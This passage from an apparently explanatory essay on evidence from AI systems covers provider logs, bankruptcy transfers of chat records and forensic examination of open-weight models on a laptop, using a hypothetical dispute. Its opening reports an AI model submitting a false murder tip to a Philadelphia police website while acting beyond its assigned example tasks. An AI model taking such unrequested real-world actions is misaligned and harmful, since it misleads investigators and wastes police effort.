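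A false tip to the Philadelphia police shows how much an outsider can depend on the provider. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on the police website PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Anthropic, the model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages (Anderson, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). CBS News reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip (*Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026).

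A website's server log might show when the form arrived and from which network address. It would not normally show which model filled in the form or what instructions the model had, so the police had to rely on Anthropic for both. There is good reason to believe Anthropic in this case, since a firm gains little from falsely admitting that its model misled a murder investigation. Halden's denial deserves less weight because it benefits Halden.

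An admission can still be incomplete. In a letter about three other incidents, all involving cybersecurity, Members of Congress complained that Anthropic would not provide information they had requested. The earliest of these happened in April 2026, and Anthropic said it went undetected for about three months. The letter asked the company to publish a full timeline and the complete findings of METR, an outside research organisation helping with the review. In Lind's case, a court could similarly appoint someone to examine the logs directly.

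### When records change hands

A provider may also go out of business before the dispute is over. If Halden went bankrupt, its records could pass to a buyer, but the sale might leave some of them out. Lind would have to obtain any missing chats from the old company, which might soon have no staff. For the chats that did transfer, the buyer's witness might be able to describe only what arrived, not how Halden's system logged them.

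Lind's lawyers should therefore send preservation demands to Halden, to whoever was managing the bankruptcy and to the buyer. They should also ask for hashes of the relevant files before the transfer, and for a statement from an engineer who knows how the logging worked. The chats would be much less useful without the matching weights and system prompts.

### Models on a private computer

If the paragraph came from an open-weight model running on Reeve's laptop, there may be no provider record, and the evidence would be on the laptop. An examiner would copy the drive without altering it, hash the copy, and look for chat databases, saved prompts, application logs, temporary files and backups.

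The model file can be unusually good evidence of the version. If its hash matches a public release, Reeve had exactly those weights, which is hard to establish for a private model. The examiner must also check for add-on files that modify the model, and for the system prompt and settings. Since anyone can obtain public weights, both sides could recompute the paragraph if the chat program had saved the prompt and seed.

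Having the file shows only that Reeve could have used the model, and a laptop's dates depend on a clock that its owner can change. Download records from the site that hosted the weights, or an automatic backup held by another company, would give dates outside Reeve's control. Finding no chat on the laptop would mean little, because some programs save no history and Reeve could have used another device. But if the examiner found drafts of the paragraph in a local model's chat history, and backups dated them to before 12 March, Reeve's story about Corvid would be very hard to believe.
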